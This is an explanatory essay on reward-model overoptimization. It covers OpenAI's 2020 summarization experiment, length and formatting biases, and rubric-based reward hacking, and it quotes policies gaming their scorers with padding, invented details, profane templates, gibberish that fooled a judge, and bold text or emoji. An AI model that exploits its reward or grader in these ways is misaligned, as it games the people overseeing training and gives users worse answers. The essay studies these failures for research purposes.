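# Reward-model overoptimization artifacts with no precedent in human writing

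## Reward models, overoptimization and where exploits come from

Developers often train a language model by having a second model, the reward model, score its answers, and then adjusting the language model to raise those scores. The reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment, so past some point, more training still raises the score but people like the answers less. This is called reward-model overoptimization. The answers fill with features that raise the score without helping the reader, such as padding, overused words, odd formatting and occasionally gibberish. Researchers disagree about where these features come from. Many resemble tricks that people have long used on examiners and customers, but a few have no known precedent in human writing.

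### From human text to a score

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers show the network the opening of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and adjust it until it predicts well what comes next. Predicting well takes more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give two examples in *The Persona Selection Model*. A network can't reliably continue a worked multiplication without some method for multiplying, and the next sentence of a story about two rivals for a job depends on what each of them wants. A pretrained network can therefore continue text in a great many human voices, admirable or not.

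Post-training turns this network into an assistant. It usually includes some imitation of sample conversations and then reinforcement learning, a method in which a system acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, apply this to text by treating the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action, which only adds that token to the text. The language model is then a *policy*, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, and the *starting model* is the same network before reinforcement learning. This set-up lacks a reward. English has no rule that settles how good an answer is, as Go has for who has won, so developers have to estimate the reward from data about what people want.

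Mostly they use comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit the *reward model* to those choices. It is usually a language model with a different last layer, one that outputs a single number instead of a next word. The standard assumption, as Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, state it, goes back to Bradley and Terry's statistical work of 1952: the probability that people prefer one answer to another is σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Fitting the model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

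loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

When both answers score the same, the formula gives the human choice a 50% probability and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

This formula uses only the differences between scores, not the reasons for people's choices. If raters tend to pick the more thorough answer, and thorough answers tend to be long, a network that measures little more than length will predict their choices fairly well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes this as compressing truthfulness, tone, safety and other qualities into one number, which best preserves the superficial signs of quality. The formula also doesn't directly constrain the scores of answers unlike any in the comparison set. Even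 for answers similar to those in the set, the fit is imperfect. Baldo and colleagues used a reward model for clinical counseling, trained on about 30,000 comparisons by psychologists, that agreed with the human choice on about 78% of held-out comparisons.

With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The *KL divergence* measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, averaged over many answers from the policy. If every answer the policy gave were 2.7 times as likely as under the starting model, the divergence would be about 1 nat; at 10 nats the factor is about 22,000. The second term of the objective is the *KL penalty*, and its coefficient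 β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence. When β is zero, the objective depends only on the score.

In practice, training proceeds in small steps. Baldo and colleagues, for instance, drew 16 answers to each prompt, subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score, and made the above-average answers more likely and the rest less likely. This procedure can spread a habit of phrasing that nobody asked for, as long as the habit appears slightly more often than chance in the above-average answers. An *artifact* is a feature that spreads because the scorer rewards it, not because it helps the reader.

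Developers can also optimize against a reward model without training the policy, by drawing n answers from a fixed model and keeping the one with the highest score. This is called *best-of-n*. The divergence from the fixed model depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 6 for n = 1,000. Best-of-n can only return answers that the fixed model wrote, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly changes the model and samples from the changed version, so it can reach answers that best-of-n would not find at any practical n.

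The score doesn't have to come from a trained reward model. Developers also prompt a general language model, called a *model judge*, to grade answers, often against written criteria. Wang and colleagues note that the target then becomes one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result. According to Baldo and colleagues, such checks are now the standard reward in those areas because training can run against them for much longer. Preference-based reward models are still used where no program can check an answer and nobody can fully specify what makes it good, as in counseling or fiction.

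### Why a rising score can mean worse answers

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once it is used for control. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* quotes this line as the origin of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Overoptimization* is an example of this law in which training continues after higher scores from the reward model have begun to go with answers people like less.

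Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the point at which further optimization against a reward model starts to reduce quality. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model, then optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose and later fell. For best-of-n, it followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. On this curve quality peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the fit was d(a − b·log d). They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended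 the data to n = 60,000. Because the gold model is itself a reward model, the experiment shows directly that two networks come to disagree, and it supports conclusions about human judgment only by analogy.

If a reward model's score were true quality plus independent random noise, some high scores would come from noise, but quality would still rise with the score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues prove this for cases where true quality is normally distributed and the noise is either normal or tightly bounded. Since their gold score fell, either the noise had much more extreme values or optimization had reached answers that the small reward models systematically misjudged.

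Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, though newcomers often confuse the two. An overfitted model has memorized its training data and does poorly on new data. An overoptimized model has learned what a particular reward model scores highly, so it scores well even on new prompts, as long as the same reward model grades its responses.

The counseling model of Baldo and colleagues shows the difference well. Each of its 200 training steps used 32 prompts from a pool of 10,000 conversations, so the policy need never have met the same conversation twice, and memorization can hardly explain the results. The reward model's score kept climbing. On MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, the policy reached 3.69 and then slid to 3.37, with the steepest drop in the rating for natural, unformulaic language. On 1,000 conversations from outside the training data,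 the share of replies that opened with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. The habit generalized without any trouble. (Language models do MindEval's grading too, which is a weakness, though three different ones recorded the decline.)

For Lambert, the problem is that the metric was never quite right. That seems correct, but the reward model could also be said to have failed to generalize, since it learned from one population of answers and training against it then produced another. This second description matters for the question of where exploits come from, because it leaves open whether the new population is ordinary human prose in different proportions or something else.

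### Inherited or found

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that models learn mainly from human data. Byrnes uses "imitative learning" to mean pretraining together with the copying of sample answers. By a rough estimate in that piece, reinforcement learning could use half the computing power of a training run and still supply only 0.01% of the information that goes into the model. Byrnes also points out that the reasoning models write before they answer remains broadly readable, even when the reward depends only on the final result and so does nothing to keep it readable. In Byrnes's view, models absorb the whole body of human ideas by imitation, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it slightly.

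Marks and colleagues describe a related view, held by some AI developers, as "post-training as elicitation", meaning that post-training mainly draws out what the network could already do. In their own version, pretraining produces a large cast of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. Models have struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, which supports it, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to have acquired the skill from scratch. *Echo Chamber* (2025) provides the most direct support. The researchers pretrained small mathematics models themselves, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. Reinforcement learning amplified one mode of the pretraining mixture, and the others collapsed.

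Applied to reward models, the view predicts familiar exploits. People pad essays, flatter, hedge and feign confidence, and pretraining text is full of all four. If a reward model overvalues one of these habits, training can amplify it. But applying the view to reward models is an extra step, because Byrnes writes about where capabilities come from, chiefly under rewards that a program can check, and Marks and colleagues write about assistants in general. The information estimate in particular is weaker evidence here than it might seem, because a training stage that adds almost nothing to what a model knows can still ruin how it writes. Commenters on Byrnes's post objected that some bits matter far more than others, and learning to open most replies with "Okay" takes very few bits.

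Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued the opposing case. In 2024 he called the trained reward model "just a vibe check" and warned that a policy soon learns to game it. A year later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a model that was trained on math problems with another model as the judge. The reward suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", to which the judge assigned a 100% probability of being right. Karpathy explained that the string was an adversarial example, an input that a network gets badly wrong although any person would see through it. In his account, the judge's training had included nothing like it, and a network with billions of parameters has endless weaknesses of this kind, which a long enough search will almost certainly find even if nobody has written such a string before.

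Researchers have known for years that optimization can find exploits that don't come from human text. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent in a boat-racing game that learned from the game's points rather than from human writing. The agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race, but it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

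A language model differs from that agent because its search starts from human prose, so most of what it samples early on will be the sort of thing people write. Karpathy's story is also a single spoken recollection, and it concerns a model used as a judge. The nearest example for trained reward models is Lambert's mention of policies that repeat rare tokens because of quirks in how the reward model was fitted. Karpathy claims both that exploits never run out and that some of them are alien. Baldo and colleagues have evidence for the first claim. They added some 15,000 comparisons that marked down the habits their counseling policy had exploited, then retrained the reward model. The benchmark score rose and fell again, this time with mostly different habits. But a habit like opening with "Okay" is hardly alien, and there are enough human mannerisms that a policy could keep finding new exploits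 among them.

Byrnes and Karpathy may not contradict each other. Byrnes pictures truly inscrutable reasoning as a run of random tokens, which the models that companies release don't produce. Karpathy's nonsense came from a training run that had plainly gone wrong. Both could be right if short or well-guarded training mostly reweights human habits, while long, unguarded training produces behavior beyond them. It is harder to say what would count as beyond them. Marks and colleagues accept that behavior extremely different from any human or fictional character would be evidence against their account. Yet when they discuss nonsense strings that make a model break its rules when given as input, they attribute the effect to something like bugs in the network that distort its portrayal of the Assistant. If nonsense in the output is explained the same way, hardly any artifact could refute the inheritance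 view. "No precedent in human writing" therefore needs a tighter definition, and there are at least three.

An artifact can be *new in form*, meaning that people never write such text. For example, a policy might correctly explain how to boil an egg and then add "yolk yolk }} wherely yolk" because that ending happens to raise the score.

An artifact can be *new in use*, meaning that people write such text, but not to please a grader. Suppose a policy ends its history essays with a harbor's tide table. Tide tables are ordinary writing, but no student has added one to an essay to get a better mark.

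An artifact can also be *new in frequency*, meaning that people write it, but far less often than the policy does. A food writer will occasionally call a soup "honest". If a policy calls four dishes out of five honest, no reader would mistake the result for a food writer's work.

The inheritance view predicts novelty in frequency, since reweighting makes existing habits more common. Novelty in form is much harder for it to explain. Its defenders could reply that a language model gives every possible string some tiny probability, so any string was "already there", but this is true of all strings and doesn't explain why a particular one appears. I expect honest disagreement about novelty in use, because the words are inherited but serve a new purpose.

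Deciding any of this for a real artifact requires comparing the trained model's output with human writing and with the starting model's output, since the starting model may have produced the artifact before reinforcement learning began. Even the starting model no longer learns only from human prose. Marks and colleagues note that pretraining data now includes text by and about earlier chatbots, which appears to shape later assistants. A stock phrase that one model picked up from its reward model can therefore reach the next through pretraining data.

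## Summaries that scored well and read badly: OpenAI's 2020 experiment

An early OpenAI experiment allows both comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) overoptimized a policy, measured how far it had moved from the starting model, and printed its summaries of Reddit posts beside summaries by the people who wrote the posts. It was the first careful demonstration that training a language model against people's recorded preferences can go too far. The models were small by today's standards and only summarized, and OpenAI made the overoptimized one only to study it. But people judged the results, whereas the scaling-law experiments of 2022 used a second reward model instead.

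### How the experiment worked

Reddit users often add a one- or two-sentence summary, called a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), to a long post. Stiennon and colleagues filtered a public collection of about three million such posts down to 123,169, roughly two thirds of them about relationships. They kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so that length would matter less, and used a rough filter to remove the more profane ones. They then trained their starting models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, to imitate the remaining summaries.

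Next, paid contractors ("labelers" in the paper) compared pairs of summaries. Their instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. "Purpose" meant that a summary should do the same job as the post, so a summary of a plea for advice should also ask for advice. "Style" meant that it should sound like the post. The team trained reward models and policies in several rounds, adding new comparisons each time. The overoptimization experiment used rm3, a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model from the third round. The policies in the paper's main results came from the fourth round.

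The researchers controlled how hard each policy optimized by varying β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. Policies trained against rm3 ended up 3.8 nats from the starting model with β at 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19.0 nats at 0.05. The final policies were trained against the newer reward models with β at 0.05. The smaller one ended up 18.0 nats away and the larger one 14.0. The overoptimized policy was about 250 nats away.

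For a 48-token summary, a total of 14 nats means that a typical token is about 1.3 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model. At 250 nats, it is about 180 times as likely.

### Where the labelers and the score parted

The researchers asked labelers to choose between each policy's summaries and the human-written ones, which the paper calls reference summaries. They could also calculate how often the reward model predicted labelers would prefer the policy's summaries, because its scores are log odds and the team had shifted them so that the reference summaries averaged zero. A summary with a score of 2 should beat an average reference summary about 88% of the time.

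With light optimization, the labelers liked the summaries better. With more, the summaries became worse, and the labelers' preference fell increasingly below the reward model's prediction. Eventually, the scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. The paper's caption calls this overfitting, but in Lambert's terms it is overoptimization.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of reference summaries. If "best" means best liked, as the context suggests, quality peaked roughly when the policy's summaries began to score higher than almost all those written by Reddit users.

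Rm3's training data helps explain why its scores failed there. OpenAI trained rm3 on about 47,000 comparisons, according to the paper. The summaries in them came from people, supervised models, and mildly optimized policies that had moved no more than 3.2 nats from their own starting models. One stated purpose of the KL penalty was to keep the policy from producing text too different from what the reward model had been trained on, but at 250 nats the penalty no longer did this.

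For the fourth round, the team added several thousand comparisons of summaries from the policies that had optimized against rm3, including the one at 19.0 nats. The final policies, at 14.0 and 18.0 nats, therefore stayed within the distance the new data covered. This is somewhat reassuring, but two policies equally far from a starting model can write quite different things. Labelers preferred the larger final policy's summaries to the human ones about 70% of the time, or 65% after the researchers corrected for length.

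The labelers who rejected the overoptimized summaries came from the same workforce whose choices had trained the reward model, so a difference in taste between two groups can't easily explain the fall in human preference. The overlap would be a weakness in a study of whether the public likes the summaries, because the labelers had learned OpenAI's idea of a good one. The main limit of the result is that the curve comes from one small, early reward model.

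Later researchers gave this curve a formula. Sun and van der Schaar describe the gap between the score a policy is trained on and an independent score as a measure of how far the policy exploits the reward model's quirks. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) still tests its method on the Reddit posts, but with a "golden" reward model as the judge instead of people.

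### Reading the overoptimized summaries

One of the posts is by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who has always wanted to try gymnastics and cheerfully asks whether it is too late to start. His own summary gives his age, sex, city and wish to learn. The overoptimized policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends "want change this dumbass shitty ass policy pls".

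The summary correctly describes the poster as a 28-year-old man who hasn't started gymnastics but would like to. It leaves out his question about whether it is too late, but so does his own summary. The rest is invented. The post, which OpenAI prints in full, contains no stubbornness, logistical excuse or "policy". He also never mentions studying, but according to the summary the delay is hurting him "academically".

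Stiennon and colleagues print eight of these summaries and comment that they "do still reflect the rough gist of the post". That is fair for some of them. One correctly describes a landlord who keeps putting off a fridge repair, and another a roommate pocketing rent. But in one post a man's girlfriend is secretive about her social networks, and the summary describes her as "obsessively snooping through personal stuff", which is nearly the reverse. In another, someone's replacement at work spends all day watching Netflix on a saved password. The summary leaves out Netflix and the password, and describes an employee who postpones a replacement for personal reasons.

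The posts differ far more than the summaries do. All eight summaries contain "despite", "negatively effecting", "dumbass", "pls", three question marks in a row and "thoghtwise", which is sometimes split into two words. Six have "stubbornly", six mention a compromise, and four have "postponees". Eight samples are too few for good estimates, and the paper doesn't explain how the team picked them, but such agreement would be very unlikely by chance alone. The KL penalty was also meant to stop a policy from settling on a single way of writing, yet these summaries use one template for posts about gymnastics, fridges and self-harm scars.

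Most of the template's parts also appear in human writing. People write "pls halp" as a joke and "effecting" for "affecting" by mistake. They leave out articles and pronouns in summaries, as several of the human summaries in the same set do. Relationship posts normally complain about someone's behavior and then ask for help. The combination looks foreign because phrases that belong in an office memo, such as "tried reasonable compromise offer", run straight into swearing, and both recur in summaries of unrelated posts. A Reddit user might write one such sentence to be funny, but probably wouldn't write the same one about a landlord and about his own hobby.

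Two of the words are harder to trace to a human writer. "Postponees" could be a slip for "postpones", and a poor speller might even make it every time. "Thoghtwise" is stranger. "Thoght" is an easy misspelling, and English allows "money-wise" and "health-wise", but the policy puts the word after a pair of adverbs, as in "both financially and relationally thoght wise?". The adverbs already express what "-wise" would, and "thought" adds no meaning. "Thoghtwise" is the best candidate in the samples for a new form. The template as a whole is new at least in how often it appears.

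The labelers' instructions may explain why much of this scored well. A plea at the end matches the purpose of an advice post, and slang matches its style. "Both financially and relationally" sounds like broad coverage, and a compromise that the other person refused adds some backstory. If the reward model learned to favor these signs of a good summary without reliably detecting whether the post supported them, it could give a high score to a 48-token text that contains them all. This is a guess, since the paper reports no test that removes one phrase at a time and scores what remains.

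The guess also explains the misspellings poorly. A careless spelling might count as style, but that doesn't explain why the same one appears in every sample. The team had filtered out the more profane summaries before training the starting models, so the comparisons behind rm3 probably contained little text as coarse as this. If so, the high score for "dumbass shitty ass" was more an extrapolation from the labelers' taste than a record of it.

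Someone who thinks that reinforcement learning mainly selects from human voices could call the result a caricature of an angry, semi-literate Reddit user. That describes the tone well and fits the posts about landlords and roommates, but it fits the cheerful gymnast's post poorly and doesn't explain the word "thoghtwise".

### Looking for blind spots by hand

The team also tested the reward models directly, by constructing pairs in which one summary was clearly meant to be better. These tests used the final reward models, not rm3, so they can't show what the overoptimized policy was exploiting. The percentages are the share of pairs in which each model scored the better summary higher.

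| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Title of the post | Title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

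The first row is impressive because reversing who did what to whom changes few words. The last row uses only posts from r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, so the added question is wrong. The smaller model still scored the summary with the question higher about two times out of three, probably because most of the training posts did ask for advice and asking had become a sign of quality in itself. The pleas that end the overoptimized summaries would fit the same bias, if rm3 had it too. Reward models still learn such shortcuts. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

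A larger reward model didn't remove the problem. It handled the needless question much better, but it scored the doubled title higher than the single one in about 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

Hand-made tests can also only catch flaws that somebody has already thought of. A researcher who has read many Reddit posts might well try adding "What should I do?" to a summary. It is hard to imagine one trying "thoghtwise", which optimization produced without anyone having to suspect it.

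### The same failure with a word-matching formula

Before reward models, researchers commonly scored summaries with ROUGE, a family of formulas that count the words or phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE has no learned parameters and uses no labelers' judgments, yet optimizing it fails in much the same way as optimizing a reward model.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a network on news articles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward. The ROUGE score for shared single words rose from 38.30 to 41.16. For 100 of the articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10. Readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18, and relevance from 7.14 to 6.32.

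Their printed example, about a Formula 1 race, starts with two good sentences but then breaks into fragments, ending "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It still scored 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the imitation-trained network's summary of the same article. The high score is easier to explain than in the rm3 case, because a stray "in" or "and" has a good chance of matching a word in the human summary, and the formula has no term for grammar. The text is new in form, since no sports reporter writes like this, and it came from a scoring rule that anyone can read in full.

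Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with their reward models using best-of-n selection, drawing up to 2,048 summaries per post from the smaller starting model. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when summaries were selected by ROUGE than by any of the reward models. ROUGE also agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models but only about 50% of pairs from the policy trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance. The larger reward model agreed with labelers on 62% of those latter pairs, about as often as the labelers agreed with one another.

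The learned scorer was better than ROUGE, but it also failed differently. Too much optimization against ROUGE produced scraps of sentences, while the policy trained against rm3 kept writing text that was recognizably about the post, with a complaint, a consequence and a request, however mangled. These failures are harder to spot automatically, because a simple check for broken sentences or missing topic words could pass much of what the labelers rejected.

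Paulus and colleagues fixed their model by combining the ROUGE reward with the original task of predicting human summaries word by word. Its score for single words shared with the human summaries was then 39.87, lower than with ROUGE alone but still higher than with imitation alone. Its readability score rose to 7.04, higher than before any reinforcement learning. The added task had roughly the same effect as the KL penalty at OpenAI.

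## Longer answers and heavier formatting

The summaries in OpenAI's 2020 experiment had to stay under 48 tokens, which left little room for the simplest exploit, writing more. The policies' summaries grew longer anyway, and the reward models also favored longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked how often the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Both rates were lower for shortening edits than for edits overall, but the reward model's fell much further.

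A reward model's bias toward length is easy to exploit because a policy can nearly always make an answer longer. It can restate the question, list more considerations or explain a poem it has just written, none of which requires more knowledge of the subject.

### A reward for length alone

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from technical forums, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both a good reply and a deliberately bad one.

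"A Long Way to Go" separates the effect of length from other improvements by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing the trained policy with the starting model within each bin. Improvements unrelated to length would raise scores among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward appeared within the bins. The other 98% came from a shift toward longer answers, which scored higher.

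That 2% is a shaky estimate, because the policy's answers had grown so much that few length bins held answers from both models. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept lengths closer together, the share was 15%. On Stack, more than half the gain was unrelated to length, but the starting model's answers there were already near the maximum length and had little room to grow.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length and trained new policies on it. This reward was highest at a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT, and fell steadily for shorter or longer answers. Simulated raters built from OpenAI's models compared the new policies' answers with the starting model's.

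| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens, starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, trained on the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens, trained on length alone | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins over starting model, trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
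| Wins over starting model, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins over starting model, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

By this measure, training with a reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons worked no better than training with a word count as the reward. The simulated raters may themselves favor length, which would inflate the scores for both kinds of training.

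But length can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone won almost as often as the policy trained on the reward model, though its answers were only about half as long. Picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave answers of 141 tokens, longer than those of the length-trained policy, but these lost slightly more often than they won. Training on length had evidently changed something besides length.

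Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged the length-only policy from padding its answers with repetitive filler. Such filler is improbable under the starting model, so the policy incurs less penalty if it lengthens its answers by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. This fits the inheritance view quite well, since the reward specified only a number of words and the penalty kept those words close to what people write.

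### How a slight skew becomes a large change

People chose the longer WebGPT answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the policy's answers more than doubled in length. Some of this amplification happened in the reward model. Its scores for answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with length, but they matched people's choices in only 61.5% of comparisons.

Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the network's scores for the two answers in each comparison during training. Most gaps stayed near zero, so in most comparisons the network had learned little that separated the chosen answer from the rejected one. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, including in most of the cases that the network got badly wrong. Length was the easiest pattern to learn from noisy choices, so it dominated the few confident predictions.

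Reinforcement learning then amplifies the bias again. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55.7% chance of winning corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.23. The policy that maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by e^(r/β), where r is the score and β is the weight of the KL penalty, then rescales the results to add up to one. With the β of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, an advantage of 0.23 multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by about 300.

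Real training stops well short of this optimum, and no reward model gives every longer answer the same bonus. Still, the calculation shows why training amplifies a mild preference. Training shifts the policy toward whatever scores higher, not toward matching how often people prefer the longer answer. If people choose the longer answer in 56 of 100 comparisons, the policy can end up giving longer answers nearly every time.

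Balancing the data fixed the problem on only some datasets, which suggests that the skew was not the only cause. The researchers discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won about equally often. This worked very well on Stack, where the new policy averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model, and the simulated raters preferred its answers to the standard policy's 57% of the time. But on WebGPT the rebalanced reward model matched human preferences in 52.6% of comparisons, barely better than chance, and on RLCD its scores still correlated with length at 0.62.

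Some preference for length is reasonable. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu et al., 2025) found that length affects model judges through the amount of information in an answer. Evaluators in *Style Over Substance* (2025) showed a preference that is harder to defend, rating answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### Rubrics that reward inclusion

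By 2026, developers were often replacing a single overall score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A model judge checks the criteria one by one, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. This should discourage padding, because filler can't satisfy a criterion such as "names the two main side effects".

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested rubric-based reinforcement learning on medical and science questions. As the policy's rubric scores rose, its answers got longer and made more claims. Every criterion in the paper's data had a positive weight, so the formula had no separate deduction for irrelevant or wrong statements. An extra paragraph might earn credit for another criterion and would seldom lose credit for one already met.

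The problem remained even when the judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria. Strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, but those without it preferred the untrained model's. The trained policy's answers improved mostly in completeness and got worse in factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between longer answers and lower quality as only correlational.

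A later experiment suggests that length itself did little of the damage. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), one variant of rubric training produced answers that were 42% shorter but no more appropriate to the question. Imitating the dataset's sample answers raised the appropriateness score from 54.1 to 66.3. Training on the rubric as a sum of points produced a score of only 25.3, even after the researchers reweighted the criteria. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only by preventing the policy from learning much. So the policy was exploiting the rubric by collecting as many items as possible, and long answers were a by-product.

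*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) supports this reading with answers from general-purpose models. Within each question, longer answers tended to score higher, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74 for all six judges. But the models' answers fell into two groups, averaging about 230 and 520 characters, with almost identical mean scores of 0.875 and 0.868. Judges with a rubric gave credit for the points an answer covered, and a short answer could cover just as many as a long one.

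Training with rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on expert-written criteria for following detailed instructions, and the average answer shrank by a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens, while perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The largest improvements were in style, phrasing and format. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers grew without limit when the researchers removed a length penalty from their rubric-based reward, but shrank to almost nothing under a standard method that rewarded only the final result.

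### Bold, lists and emoji

Formatting is even easier to add than length, because a policy can bold a phrase without changing a word. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected 200 answers containing each feature they tested and made a copy of each answer without that feature. They then recorded how often each scorer favored the original. An unbiased scorer would favor it about half the time.

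| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a model judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic, a model trained to judge | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |

All four models strongly favored bold text, but they differed completely on emoji. A policy trained against Skywork-Critic would be rewarded for adding emoji everywhere, while one trained against FsfairX would be rewarded for removing them. Differences like these are hard to attribute to a shared human taste.

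Zhang and colleagues also looked at votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The visitors favored longer answers, bold text, lists and exclamation marks, though generally less strongly than GPT-4 did. Unlike GPT-4, they didn't favor emoji or links.

LMSYS, which ran the site, made its own estimate in *Does style matter?* (2024). It already ranked models with a Bradley–Terry formula, which gave each model a strength that predicted its wins. The new version added terms for the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold phrases. The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. In an otherwise even match, a one-unit advantage in the scaled length difference would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while the same advantage in bold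 would raise it to 50.5%.

These adjustments dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational and that good answers may need to be long. The 50.5% for bold also isn't directly comparable with the 89.5% in Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs, but the gap is so large that model scorers probably amplify a faint human preference.

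Leaderboards have since started correcting for style. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates which answer a benchmark's language-model judge would have chosen if both had been the same length. This adjustment raised the benchmark's correlation with the Arena's rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and emotional tone to the Arena's controls, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

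A small amount of biased data can give a reward model such a bias. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 comparisons, from which they had removed every answer containing bold text or a list. The resulting reward model favored lists 51% of the time. Adding about 100 comparisons (0.14%) in which the answer with a list always won raised this to 71.5%, and adding about 500 (0.7%) raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

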